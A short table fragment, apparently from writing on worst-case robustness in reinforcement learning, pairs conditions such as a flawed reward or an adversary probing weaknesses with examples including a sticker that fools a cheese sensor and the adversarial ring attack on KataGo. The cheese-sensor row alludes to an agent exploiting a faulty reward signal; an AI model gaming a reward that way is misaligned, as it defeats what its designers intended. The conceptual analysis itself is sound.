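| The reward is wrong in some configurations | Misleading | The sticker that sets off the cheese sensor |
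| Training stopped far from equilibrium, and someone is looking for weaknesses | Misleading | KataGo and the ring attack |
| Every policy has the same worst case | Uninformative under maximin, though regret may still help | A set with an unsolvable maze |
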